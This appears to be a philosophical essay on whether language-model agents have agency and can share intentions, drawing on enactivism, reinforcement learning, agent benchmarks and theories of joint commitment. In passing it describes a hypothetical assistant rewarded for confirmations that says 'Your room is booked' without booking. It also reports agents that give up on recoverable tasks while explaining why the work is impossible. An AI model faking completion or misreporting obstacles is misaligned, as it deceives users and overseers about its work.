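| Restore its health after every encounter | Benefit of the right answer that reaches the next encounter | 0 | 0 |

Health had a small effect on the agents' choices. Even when the researchers changed an agent's expected life from 50 encounters to one, only about five percentage points of probability moved between the four responses. Scrambling the memories had a much larger effect, roughly cancelling what the agents had learned about phrasing. The agents' answers also affected protection. Its probability rose by 0.34 in one population and 0.33 in the other when the researchers forced an agent to give the right kind of answer instead of the wrong one.

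To test precariousness, Chen and Chen continued each agent's life in three versions. In the first, damage accumulated until the agent died. In the second, the agent suffered damage during an encounter but then got its health back. In the third, its health never changed. The agents that couldn't die worked for points instead, but they still used the phrasing they had learned, and it still got them protection. Using this knowledge extended the agent's life only in the mortal version, by 1.3 turns in one population and 1.0 in the other, out of a maximum of 40.

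This shows that the three parts do separate jobs in this machine, but it is much weaker evidence that linguistic agency needs precariousness. The researchers restored health before each encounter, so no benefit to health could carry over from the last one, and the zeros in the table follow from that design. The points that the undying agents worked for didn't depend on health either. If anything, the comparison supports the doubt that stakes matter, because what the agents had learned about using words survived without stakes.

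The agent's speech is also very limited. A fixed program turns its choice among the four responses into set phrases, and the agent isn't a language model. Chen and Chen claim only that it has linguistic agency under their own definition. They acknowledge that a system that produced itself and generated its own norms would be a stronger case.

### Whether simulated survival is survival

An enactivist could object that nothing in the simulation really dies, because the agent can be restarted from a saved state and a bacterium can't. Chen and Chen continued the same saved agent along several futures, and it survived only some of them.

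The fact that an agent can be copied doesn't settle whether it has anything at stake. If someone could duplicate a bacterium atom by atom, sugar would still be good for each copy. A bigger problem is that the simulated agent's health doesn't keep anything going. The agent dies when its health reaches zero because a rule in the program stops it there, and the programmers could as easily have written a rule that stopped it at 100. They also wrote the formula by which it values a longer life. By Barandiaran and Almendros's standard, its norm is therefore as external as a language model's loss function.

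Chen and Chen call their agent's mortality functional, meaning that within one life nothing restores the agent after death. They leave open what would change if the damage were physical, and they propose giving such an agent a low-risk physical body that can suffer some irreversible damage. Such a machine would have something to lose, although engineers would still have chosen what it tries to protect.

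### Goals without metabolism

Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, so they see no reason why a goal must come from the need to stay alive. Barandiaran and Almendros set out a version of this view using the example of someone who reads that it will rain, knows that umbrellas keep people dry, and takes one. Language models can make the same inference. A model without a body can't pick up the umbrella, but it can tell someone else to, and functionalists don't think the inference depends on how information comes in or instructions go out.

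Barandiaran and Almendros reply that this counts too much as agency, since not every output of a system is an action. They are right about that, but a functionalist can also explain what makes an output an action. A person reaching for a bike will reach somewhere else if the bike moves, while the wind doesn't adjust in this way. Tomasello's account of feedback systems explains this difference without referring to metabolism.

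Human goals are a further problem for anyone who ties goals to survival, since a hunger striker pursues a goal that puts their life at risk. Barandiaran and Almendros can explain the hunger strike because, on their account, norms can also come from an identity made up of habits. But if a network of habits can ground goals, a functionalist can ask whether software could have one too, perhaps through goals acquired by reinforcement. Barandiaran and Almendros don't rule this out, and say that new forms of agency may yet emerge in digital systems.

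They are still right about one difference between the bacterium and the model. Sugar sustains the process by which the bacterium seeks it, but a correct answer doesn't sustain the model in the same way. Developers may withdraw a model that answers badly, so its future does depend on its answers, but it is the developers who keep it running.

Tom Froese, himself an enactivist, challenges enactivism in *Sense-Making Reconsidered* by arguing that language models are a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker. He says the models have a competence that enactivists had long thought required sense-making, their term for a living being's perspective. Either the models make sense of things without a living body, or this competence never required sense-making. Froese thinks the second answer would undermine the enactive claim that human thinking depends on lived experience, so he accepts the first.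 He seems to have changed his mind, since he had earlier co-written *Against AI Understanding and Sentience* with Christoph Durt and Thomas Fuchs.

Barandiaran and Almendros avoid this dilemma by regarding a language model as a library that talks, whose intelligence comes from the people who wrote its training text. On this account, the competence did require sense-making, which the writers carried out. This explains where the competence came from better than it explains how a model handles a problem that none of those writers faced.

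### The person on life support

An agent does not have to keep itself alive unaided. A person on a ventilator who dictates an email is plainly an agent, even though she would die without the machine and the people who run it.

Barandiaran and Almendros discuss a nurse taking care of a patient. The care serves the patient's own norms, but the nurse is the one acting, so the patient isn't acting in that respect. The patient could still count as acting when she dictates an email. They could add that even if she depends on a ventilator, the machine only moves air, while her body keeps repairing itself and her habits and plans are still her own.

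This is a good reply, but it weakens the enactivists' case on individuality. If a person can depend completely on others for survival and still be an agent, then a language model's dependence on people to maintain it doesn't show that it isn't one. Enactivists have to rely on the stronger claim that a model contributes nothing to maintaining itself. That seems true of today's chatbots, but it would be less clearly true of an agent that repaired its own software and earned money to pay for its computing.

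### What evidence could move either side

Birhane and McGann allow that engineers might one day build artificial linguistic agents, but say that fluent text could never be evidence that they had succeeded. They would look at how a system takes part in embodied activity where something is at stake for it. A machine whose own needs shaped what it said, and which invented new ways to say it when others obstructed it, would fit much of their description. A functionalist should expect to find the same abilities in a system whose goals somebody else supplied.

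Researchers could test this by comparing machines that differ only in whether they can suffer lasting damage. Unlike Chen and Chen, they would need to measure something that the damage isn't designed to affect, such as whether a machine keeps a promise to a partner after an easier option appears. If the vulnerable machines did better in ways that no assigned goal could reproduce, functionalists would have to take bodies more seriously. If they did no better, it would be hard to argue that a system needs something at stake to behave like an agent. An enactivist could still say that the invulnerable machines only behaved like agents, but no experiment of this kind could count against that claim.

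## What acting and getting feedback adds

A system can learn from the consequences of its actions even if none of them threatens its survival. Reinforcement learning, which the developers of the leading language models all use, works this way.

### How reinforcement learning works

In reinforcement learning, a system takes an action in some state and receives a numerical reward. The action also affects which state comes next. For a language model, the state is the text so far, and the action is what it writes next, either a single token or a whole reply. The reward may come from people who judge the reply, from another model that predicts their judgments, or from a program that checks whether a task was completed.

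Suppose someone types "book the room" to an assistant that can send commands to a booking system. In this simplified example, the assistant can only write "Sure, I'll book it now" and stop, or send a command that books the room. In the text it learned from, the sentence followed such requests 90% of the time and the command 10% of the time.

Next-token training favours a model that matches these proportions. If we count each reply as one token, a model that gives the sentence a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of:

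−(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33

A model that instead gives the command a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of about 2.08. Training therefore keeps the assistant writing the sentence, although writing it never books anything.

Now suppose that developers give a reward of 1 if the room ends up booked and 0 if it doesn't. One common method, the policy gradient, changes the model's weights after each attempt:

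change in weights = step size × (reward − expected reward) × gradient of ln P(action | state)

The gradient points in the direction that makes the action more likely. The weights move that way if the reward was higher than expected and the opposite way if it was lower, and a bigger difference moves them further.

At first the assistant books the room in one attempt out of ten, so the expected reward is 0.1. Let a single weight w set the probability of the command, with P = 1/(1 + e^−w), and let the step size be 1. At P = 0.1, w is about −2.20. When the assistant sends the command, the reward is 0.9 higher than expected and the gradient is 0.9, so w rises by 0.81 and the probability of the command goes from 10% to 20%. When the assistant writes the sentence instead, the reward is 0.1 lower than expected and the gradient is −0.1, so w rises by only 0.01. After enough attempts the assistant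 will send the command nearly every time, even though the sentence is still far more common in its training text.

### Butlin's minimal agency

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that reinforcement learning is enough to make a system an agent in a minimal sense. He starts from Fred Dretske's theory of action, in which a bird acts when it pecks at red pellets because it has learned to. Seeing red now causes the bird to peck because pecking at red things got it food in the past.

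Butlin thinks Dretske's theory counts too many systems as agents. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, meets Dretske's conditions because it learned to label pictures of pandas through internal states that correspond to pandas. But it doesn't seem to pursue anything. Its labels don't affect which picture comes next, so it can't learn to choose labels for their later effects.

DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score, does have to learn this. A move that scores nothing may be the only way to reach a position where the high scores are. DQN keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow from action a in state s, and corrects it in the direction of this error:

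R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the immediate reward, Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the next state, and γ makes later rewards count for a little less. Suppose the assistant has to look up which rooms are free before it can book one. All its estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and it corrects each error in full. The first successful booking raises the value of booking to 1. The next time it looks up the free rooms, it gets no reward, but it reaches a state where the best action is worth 1. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so looking up the rooms now has a value of 0.9, which is credit passed back from the booking it made possible.

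On Butlin's account, an agent is a system that has learned to select its outputs through a process sensitive to this instrumental value. He excludes systems that only learn which of several levers gives the most reward, because pulling a lever doesn't change the situation they face next. For the same reason, the assistant with two replies and one step would not count as an agent, but the version that learns to look up the rooms first would.

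### Three systems

A pre-trained model is not an agent on this account, because its guesses in training never affect its later inputs, so it can't learn to exploit such effects. When someone uses it to write a long text, each word it produces becomes part of its input, but it hasn't been trained to choose words for what they make possible later.

It is less obvious whether a post-trained assistant is an agent once its weights no longer change. Butlin says that freezing a system doesn't stop it from being an agent, because its past learning still explains its outputs. It is harder to say whether the assistant learned in the right way. Developers may have rewarded it for single replies to unrelated prompts. If the whole reply is the action, this is close to pulling levers for separate rewards. If each token is an action, every token changes the input for the next one and the reward depends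 on the whole sequence, so the assistant can learn to begin a reply in a way that helps it finish well. Treating tokens as actions fits Butlin's conditions better, but the agency it supports would extend only to the end of the reply.

On Butlin's account, a language-model system clearly qualifies as an agent if developers trained it on whole tasks, with commands, results and a reward at the end. Letting a model observe the results of its outputs isn't enough by itself, because the account depends on how the system came to behave as it does. Butlin denies agency to a system trained to imitate a reinforcement learner, even if the two would always do the same thing. But he does count a model as an agent if it predicts how its outputs would change the situation, evaluates the possible results, and chooses accordingly. A system that reasons about which command would let it finish the tests might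 qualify this way.

The conclusion that the copy is not an agent is hard to accept. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, distinguishes theories that base agency on a system's internal organisation from those that base it on behaviour. A good enough copy could satisfy either kind. Butlin also accepts that an exact replica of a person that formed by chance would not at first be an agent, much as Davidson denied that his swamp double had thoughts. Tomasello defines agency by how behaviour is organised, and by that definition the copy would be an agent if it checked its results and adjusted.

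Other theorists ask for more than sensitivity to reward. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines an agent by its ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. DQN stores values without modelling outcomes, so it would not count as an agent under this definition. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, treats a similar ability as a further level of agency, at which systems use a model of their environment to search ahead and can act for reasons.

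### Whose goal the reward expresses

A sceptic can say that the goal belongs to the developers, because they choose the reward. Butlin replies that a learning history can give a system goals in roughly the way natural selection gives the heart the function of pumping blood. The goal belongs to the whole system because the goal's contribution to reward explains why the system produces its outputs. Butlin doesn't claim that the system has the goal in mind, as a person might.

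Chai and Railton agree that people currently set most of the goals of AI agents. For example, a passenger names the destination and the driverless car works out the route. But they don't think agency requires goals to come from outside, since animals and people revise their final goals as well as their plans.

The reward can also differ from what the developers wanted. Suppose they reward the booking assistant whenever the user sees a confirmation, and it learns to write "Your room is booked" without booking anything, which gets the same reward for less work. The developers wanted booked rooms, so their goal can't explain this behaviour by itself. This is a reason to attribute the goal of producing confirmations to the assistant, although it didn't choose that goal. Enactivists would still object that the goal does nothing to keep the assistant in existence.

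### Seven capacities

Instead of a single test, Chai and Railton list seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees. Even a sponge larva that swims toward light has some of them. They don't grade particular language models on the list, but the three systems would come out roughly like this:

| Capacity | Pre-trained model | Assistant with frozen weights | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
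| Representing its surroundings, itself and its options | What the text describes | The conversation and its own role in it | Also files, tools and the results of its commands |
| Goal-directedness | Only the goals of characters it writes | Giving answers that people prefer | Finishing the task |
| Expectation (assigning values to its options) | Predicts words without valuing them | Implicit in the replies that training favoured | Can also compare likely results before acting |
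| Decision-making | Very little | Selects a reply when prompted | Selects and starts commands |
| Planning and self-monitoring | A few words ahead at most, on current evidence | In its written reasoning | Over many steps, unreliably |
| Learning from results | Only from prediction errors in training | Within a conversation | Within a task, or longer if it keeps notes |
| Autonomy | None | Little, since it waits for prompts | Some, within the task |

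Chai and Railton agree with the sceptic about recorded text. They use "situated agency" to mean the capacity to deal with an environment and other agents as the situation requires, to get something done. They say this takes much more than a statistical model of text, however large, and that web access doesn't make up the difference. A language model on its own can only respond to prompts.

They don't require the system to have a body, however. Their example is a pair of smart glasses that guides the wearer through a task. The wearer does all the moving, while the software tracks the results and adapts its instructions. By the same reasoning, a language-model agent acts on its surroundings through someone else when it asks a programmer to restart a server and changes its plan when the restart fails.

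### A stricter threshold

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, think that listing degrees of agency misses the difference between having some features of an agent and being one. In their model, an agent need not be alive or conscious. Its actions depend on, and change, its own accessible history, the range of things it can do, and its environment. It must also develop new goals while pursuing the ones it started with. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns to crack open food with a stone may start trying to crack open everything it finds.

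A pre-trained model has no history of its own, and an assistant that starts each conversation afresh has very little. Language-model agents come closer to meeting the conditions for agency. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil discuss a 2023 experiment by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, in which ChatGPT controlled the inhabitants of a simulated village. The inhabitants remembered events, made plans, and acted on both, so they arguably met the conditions inside the simulation. But they sometimes retrieved the wrong memory or made up details. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that no language model was yet an agent in the real world, because developers prepare each system for particular uses and prescribe what it should learn.

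The objection about memory is weaker in 2026, when many agents keep notes from one day to the next. The requirement for new goals is harder to assess. An agent that writes a small program to speed up its tests, and then improves that program for its own sake, would be behaving somewhat like the capuchin. Developers would probably regard this as a fault and train it away, so its absence wouldn't show that such systems are incapable of it.

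### Success on long tasks

Language-model agents now finish tasks that take people many hours. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave GPT-4, released in 2023, a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, released in 2025, a horizon of 214 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that METR's tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons.

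A long horizon is good evidence that a system can choose actions, check results and adjust. It is weaker evidence that the system keeps to a goal, because the task may contain nothing that would draw it away. A system can also keep to its goal and fail because it lacks skill. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly recommends looking beyond final success, because the final result doesn't separate a lucky success from a robust one.

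### Keeping to a goal

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) tested whether models keep to a goal under pressure. Each model managed a simulated stock portfolio with instructions to maximise profit, while news and stakeholder messages pushed it towards the incompatible goal of reducing emissions. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted towards low-emission stocks, but the newer models hardly drifted.

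The newer models did much worse when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, even though they were still instructed to maximise profit. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

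Andreas's account of language models suggests an explanation. A model trained to infer an author's goal from a text will infer from this record that the investor cares about emissions. The models that continued the drift may have been acting on that goal instead of the one in their instructions. If so, a habit from pre-training is interfering with a goal that post-training should protect. It would also mean that a model can pursue a goal steadily just because its record contains no evidence of a different one, which is less than a settled intention.

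An agent should drop an intention when it has a good reason to, such as a new instruction from the person who set the task. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues rewrote the instructions after 15 steps, changing the goal from profit to low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, failing either to register the new goal or to adopt it.

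In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents partway through 165 tasks on websites with a message from the user that added a requirement, corrected a mistake, or withdrew a detail. When the user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5, the best of six models, completed 91 of the tasks, compared with 22 when it never received the addition. It clearly used the new information, but it still failed almost half the time. Most of the successes came within about ten actions of the interruption.

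When agents hit a setback, they can give up too soon or unhelpfully repeat the same action. *ComplexMCP* (2026) describes models that give up after a temporary tool error they could have recovered from, and finds this especially common in GPT-5, which tended to write fluent explanations of why the task was impossible. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) summarises another test, in which agents called the same tool three or more times in a row in up to 22.2% of trials. Developers partly compensate with software around the model, such as a Google add-on that retries a failed tool up to three times and prompts the model to reflect on the error. The persistence then belongs more to the whole loop of model and software than to the model, which is not an objection if the whole loop is the agent.

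*OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether an agent can hold a plan over time. It put six systems in charge of simulated household and work matters for 60 days. In one case, an insurer lists a premium as unpaid although a bank receipt shows the payment. The agent has to connect the two records, get permission to contact both parties, and fix the problem before the deadline. Nobody gives it a list of such problems. Five of the six systems began a new conversation each day and relied on saved notes and records.

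The systems dealt with between 23.6% and 61.6% of the problems. OpenAI's Astra did best, though it ran in different software from the others. In almost half of the failures, the agent had obtained all the key facts in time. Grok correctly identified 50.2% of the problems in time but took effective action on only 28.0%. One agent recorded a rejected request as an order to wait for another document, and was still waiting days later, although the rejection contained no such instruction. Reminders prompted some agents to resume work, but later steps still missed the deadline.

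Many of these agents started on a plan but never worked out the later steps, as if Bratman, in his example, had reached the airport without working out how to get to his sister's house. The agent that kept waiting followed its note for days, as an agent should follow a plan, but it had stopped checking whether the note was right. Current agents therefore pursue goals in the modest sense, but they are less reliable at sticking to a plan while remaining ready to revise it, which an intention requires.

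### Whether this answers the sceptic

Anyone who defends language-model agents by pointing to reinforcement learning concedes part of the sceptical argument. If Butlin is right, predicting recorded text doesn't produce an agent, and developers had to add training in which outputs had consequences. Mumford, who is sceptical of language models, makes a similar point about humans in *AIs and Humans with Agency* (2026). He says people take about twenty years to develop mature agency, through experience, mistakes and feedback from others. On this argument, models have had too little feedback of the right kind, and more training could in principle supply it.

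But the consequences of an action can all arrive as text. The booking assistant sends commands and reads replies, and it can learn from them to look up the free rooms before booking one, without eyes or hands. If "text alone" includes interactive text, reinforcement learning shows that text alone can produce agency in the modest sense.

Recorded text also contributes more than the concession suggests, because pre-training on it makes useful actions likely enough to be reinforced. The assistant could learn to send the booking command because it already sent it one time in ten. If it had sent the command one time in a billion, it would almost never have received a reward to learn from. AlphaZero, which Chai and Railton discuss, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without human games, but a board game has a limited set of legal moves and rules that determine who won, while someone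 booking a room can type anything.

A system may not even need to act during training to become an agent. Q-learning, the method DQN uses, can learn from a log of somebody else's actions if the log includes the rewards. A system that learned to book rooms this way would have learned from records alone, but its learning would still have depended on what each action led to. Butlin doesn't discuss this case, but his definition seems to allow it. If so, pre-training mainly lacks a way of valuing outcomes. The sceptic's inference that learning from recorded text doesn't produce agency would then hold for next-token prediction, but not for every way of learning from records.

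None of this gives the assistant a commitment to the person who asked for the room. Training that rewards booked rooms reinforces the same command whether or not the assistant has promised to send it. If the assistant earned a higher reward for letting another customer have the room, the same training would teach it to break its promise.

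## What a joint intention requires

Two strangers walk down Fifth Avenue at the same pace, each leaving the other enough room. Nearby, two friends are taking a walk together. Asarnow's *Shared Agency without Shared Intention* compares pairs like these and notes that they might look exactly alike for a while. Responding to each other doesn't set the friends apart, because strangers on a crowded pavement also adjust to avoid colliding. A booking assistant and its customer adjust to each other too, so to know whether they are doing anything together, we have to know what else makes the friends' walk a joint one.

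### Plans that fit together

Bratman thinks the friends have ordinary intentions, of the kind that guide a person's own plans, except that these intentions concern both of them and depend on each other. He gives five conditions that he thinks are together enough for a shared intention, without claiming that every one is necessary. His example is two people who share an intention to travel to Boston:

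- Each intends that they both travel to Boston. This can't yet mean "travel together intentionally", or the definition would be circular.
- Each intends that they get there partly through the other's intention. Throwing the other person into the trunk of a car wouldn't count.
- Each intends that their detailed plans will fit together and that each will respond to what the other does.
- Each will keep the intention if the other does, and only if the other does, other things being equal.
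- All of this is out in the open between them.

One might object that people can't intend what they don't control, and neither traveller controls the other. Bratman answers that if each knows the other will continue as long as they do, each can be confident that intending the trip will lead to it. Their intentions may depend on each other because going alone would be no fun, because each needs help boarding the plane, or because they have exchanged promises.

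These conditions explain why partners help each other. If one traveller can't manage the luggage, the other has a reason to help, because she intends that they both get to Boston and refusing would get in the way of her own plan. Bratman explains the help by the requirement that every planner take the necessary means to an end, without appealing to a duty to the other person. The two can even have quite different reasons for making the trip.

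A joint intention requires more than each person intending that everyone does something. Ludwig, in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, imagines four neighbours around a courtyard who have each chosen the national anthem for an audition. Each knows that the other three practise at six with their windows open, and plans to sing along, but doesn't know that the others have the same plan. At six they all sing the anthem together, as each of them intended, but they aren't intentionally doing it together.

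Ludwig agrees with Bratman on the main points but thinks Bratman's conditions are stricter than a joint intention requires. Saboteurs who agree not to contact each other during a mission can share an intention even though they can't respond to one another. Sue and Jake may agree to paint half a house each, misunderstand where Jake was supposed to start, and still paint the house together. For Ludwig, the core of a joint intention is that each person intends the joint action by way of the others' intentions. Interdependence and common knowledge help keep those intentions stable. If he is right, two programs could share an intention without exchanging messages while they work, provided each intended the whole job and counted on the other's intention to do its part.

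Asarnow goes further and argues that acting together doesn't require plans. Small children and some animals pursue goals over short periods without planning ahead. If they enjoy doing things with others and understand what others believe and want, Asarnow thinks they can act together as fully as adults can, though not over long periods. If that's right, the evidence that language-model agents are bad at keeping to plans counts against their ability to carry out long projects with a partner, but not necessarily against their ability to take part in a joint action that lasts a minute. Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2022), in *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly*, try to avoid relying on any particular kind of mental state. Such an account might be easier to apply to machines, since nobody would first have to settle whether a machine's internal states are intentions.

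John Searle treats "we intend" as a basic attitude in each person's head that can't be reduced to a set of "I intend" attitudes. Bratman (2022), in *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together*, objects that this leaves out the practical relations between the people involved. If a we-intention depends only on what is in one participant's head, a model could in principle have one while the programmer regarded it as a tool.

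### What partners owe each other

Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, starts with an example in which Marta and José are walking to the bank together and José suddenly stands still. Marta is in a position to ask why, demand that he keep walking, and rebuke him, but a bystander isn't. If José announces that he is going home, Marta may feel that he should have asked for her agreement first. Patty and Fred, by contrast, meet by chance and walk along talking. They understand that they are walking together only as long as it suits them both, so Patty can stop whenever she likes.

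Gilbert explains joint intention with the idea of a joint commitment. In the basic case, two people form one when each openly expresses readiness to be committed with the other, and this is common knowledge between them. They are then committed to pursuing a goal "as a body", meaning that their combined actions should resemble those of a single person with that goal. Unless they agreed otherwise, neither can cancel the commitment alone. Each can make demands of the other because they imposed the commitment together.

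These obligations are not moral ones. In Gilbert's sense, people who agree to commit a crime together owe it to each other to do their parts, although morally they shouldn't do them or ask each other to. The commitment also doesn't depend on what the parties privately want. Marta may plan to start a quarrel halfway so that they give up, and José may plan to complain about his knee. In Gilbert's view, getting to the bank is still their collective goal if that is what they openly agreed.

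### When a partner may stop

Researchers who want to build cooperating machines need to decide what each machine should do when circumstances change. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) illustrates the problem with two drivers. A leads B home until B knows the way, and each intends to do his part as long as the other does. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he has no reason to go on leading, and these intentions allow him to speed away. The convoy can break up even when neither driver gives up. If B has engine trouble and pulls over, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on. B may foresee this and be afraid to pull over.

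Levesque and colleagues begin with a single agent that is committed to a goal p for a reason q. The agent believes that p isn't true yet and wants it to be. It keeps wanting this until it believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q no longer holds.

The definition of individual commitment can't be extended to a pair just by replacing "believes" with "mutually believe" throughout. Suppose A alone learns that p is impossible. A can't go on pursuing p, yet the revised definition requires both agents to keep the goal until they mutually believe that it is impossible. By that definition, the pair were never jointly committed in the first place.

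Levesque and colleagues solve the problem with what they call a weak goal. An agent x has p as a weak goal with respect to y if one of the following is true:

- x doesn't believe that p is true yet, and wants it to become true.
- x believes that p is true, and wants x and y to mutually believe this.
- x believes that p will never be true, and wants x and y to mutually believe this.

They then define a joint persistent goal, writing MB for what x and y mutually believe:

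JPG(x, y, p, q) = MB(p is not yet true) AND MB(each wants p) AND [until MB(p) or MB(never p) or MB(not q): MB(each has p as a weak goal)]

An agent that privately finds out that a shared goal has been achieved or can't be can stop working on it, but gains a new goal of making sure its partner knows too.

Suppose two programs share a coding task, with one working on the parser and the other on the tests. Their goal, p, is that the parser reads a new file format and passes its tests, and their reason, q, is that the programmer wants the format supported. Both know that the parser can't read the format yet, and each has told the other that it wants to change this.

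If the testing program runs every test overnight and they all pass, it has to notify the parsing program, which might otherwise keep rewriting a parser that already works.

Suppose instead that the parsing program discovers that the files are encrypted and nobody has the key. It can no longer pursue p, so strictly speaking the joint persistent goal ends, but the parsing program still has the goal of telling the testing program until both know. The testing program should keep writing tests even if it suspects that its partner has given up. This may waste some effort, but Levesque and colleagues think it is rational, because each program can count on the other to tell it if the work is futile, and the project would fail if either quit at the first doubt.

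Finally, suppose the programmer tells the testing program that nobody needs the format any more. The 1990 definition handles this awkwardly, since it requires the testing program to keep pursuing p until both programs know that the reason for it is gone. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) takes the same approach. Notes on the paper from MIT OpenCourseWare list irrelevance, along with success and impossibility, among the things that team members need to communicate.

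One message may not be enough for the programs to mutually believe that the files are encrypted, because each has to know it, know that the other knows it, and so on. If messages can get lost, the sender needs an acknowledgement, but the acknowledgement can get lost too, and no number of further messages can make the programs completely certain that the belief is mutual. Levesque and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that agents can always reach the right mutual belief. They also mention that q could include an expiry date, after which both sides treat the commitment as over.

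Some conditions in these accounts are functional, meaning they concern how the parties' internal states work and what those states lead them to do. Others are normative and concern what the parties may demand of each other.

| Condition | Account | Kind | In the coding task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each intends the joint action, partly through the other's intention | Bratman | Functional | Each program plans for a working, tested parser, counting on the other's part |
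| Plans fit together, and each responds to the other | Bratman | Functional | The tests change when the parser's output changes |
| Each keeps the intention only if the other does | Bratman | Functional | Neither goes on alone once the other has clearly withdrawn |
| The arrangement is common knowledge | Bratman, Gilbert, Levesque and colleagues | Functional | Both can see who has taken on what |
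| Whoever learns that the goal is reached or hopeless wants the other to know | Levesque and colleagues | Functional | The parsing program reports the encrypted files |
| Neither can cancel the commitment alone | Gilbert | Normative | Announcing "I'm leaving" isn't enough |
| Each may demand that the other continue, and object if it stops | Gilbert | Normative | The testing program has a complaint that a bystander lacks |

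Bratman also relies on norms, but his are norms of consistency and coherence that apply to each planner separately. Someone who breaks them is irrational but does not owe anyone an apology for that alone.

The rule about telling one's partner resembles an obligation, but the definition contains no obligations. Suppose the parsing program loses interest and leaves without telling its partner. The definition requires each program to keep at least a weak goal until both know the goal's status. The parsing program did not, so by this definition the two never had a joint persistent goal. Gilbert would say that they had a joint commitment and that the parsing program is now breaking it. People talk about commitments largely because partners sometimes break them, so a definition that makes this impossible is missing something important.

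### The manufactured creatures

Bratman and Gilbert debated their views in a pair of lectures and replies published in 2022. Bratman argued that the ordinary idea of acting together includes both a rough understanding of what people do when they act together and a rough understanding of what they normally owe each other. He thinks Gilbert is wrong to make the obligations part of what acting together is.

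Bratman uses her own example of the insincere walkers. If neither Marta nor José intends to reach the bank, we would expect their walk to break down. Their agreement may still give each grounds for complaint, but it doesn't explain coordinated walking as a shared intention would. He adds that anyone who claims that partners always have obligations to each other has to defend this in hard cases, such as when one partner has coerced or deceived the other, or in his example of a string quartet whose members insist that they owe one another nothing. Bratman (2008) reports Daniel Markovits's comparison of such arrangements to employment at will, in which either side may leave whenever it wants.

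Gilbert replied with a story about a buyer, Dee, who wants human-like creatures that will carry a heavy table up the steps to her house, play string quartets, and play together nicely in their free time. Two firms make offers. The Bratman firm's creatures have intentions that depend on each other in the way Bratman describes. Dee worries that one of them might opt out, because people can change or cancel their own intentions. The firm offers to give the creatures a moral sense but can't guarantee the results. A creature might start following Ayn Rand, a novelist who defended selfishness, and leave when it felt like it.

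The Gilbert firm's creatures understand joint commitments and can make them. They know that none of them can withdraw alone and that each owes it to the others to do its part. Dee fears they will be unhappy, always dreading one another's rebukes. The firm assures her that they can also help and encourage each other when that works better. Her main concern is efficiency, so she buys from the Gilbert firm.

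The story gives good reason to think that joint commitments are useful, but a third firm could offer Dee something similar without them. Its creatures would follow the rule of Levesque and colleagues. Each would work toward the goal until it learned that the goal was finished, hopeless or pointless, and would then make sure the others knew before it left. The creatures would carry Dee's table reliably without owing one another anything. If one malfunctioned and dropped its end, the others might look for a way to finish the job, but they wouldn't feel let down, because they would have no notion of having a claim on each other.

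The Gilbert firm's creatures are also reliable because they believe that they are jointly committed. They would carry the table equally well if this belief were false. Gilbert could respond that the belief can hardly be false if they all share it and have openly expressed their readiness, because on her account that is how joint commitments come about. This is plausible for people, but for a machine it depends on whether its words really express readiness.

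### Being committed and behaving as if committed

Gilbert doesn't think a creature's origin affects whether it can make joint commitments. She imagines a world of creatures that do, and allows that they might have been made in a factory or have evolved. Bratman's account doesn't mention origins, so a designed creature shares an intention if it has states that work as his five conditions require. Its behaviour might mislead an observer about those states, but once the observer knows how the states work, there is no further fact to discover about whether the creature shares an intention.

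Gilbert's account is harder to apply because it gives the parties authority over each other. A machine that apologised whenever anyone complained wouldn't show that it recognised this authority. It would give better evidence if it asked its partner's permission before leaving and objected when the partner left without asking, but told a bystander who complained that it was none of their business. Even this behaviour could come from recorded text, which is full of people making these distinctions. The machine's actions are more informative than its words. For example, it should turn down an easier or better-rewarded job because it has already taken on the tests, without being reminded.

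In Gilbert's story, Dee decides what her creatures jointly commit themselves to, except in their free time. Each creature's right to object is supposed to come from having imposed the commitment along with the others, so if Dee imposed it, perhaps only she can complain. But people can make a commitment to each other even when someone else chooses their goal. Two removal workers carry a table because their employer tells them to, and one can still object if the other lets go.

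Robbins, Evans and Bryson (2023), in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, see a more basic difference between a designed machine and a worker. They argue that collaborators must have similar status, meaning they are capable of comparable intentional action, moral agency or responsibility, or at least behave as if they were. A machine may have considerable freedom in how it does something, but at least one person always chooses its purpose, and that person's interests may differ from those of the person working with the machine. Robbins and colleagues point out that an employer will probably own a worker's AI "co-worker", which makes it an extension of capital rather than labour.

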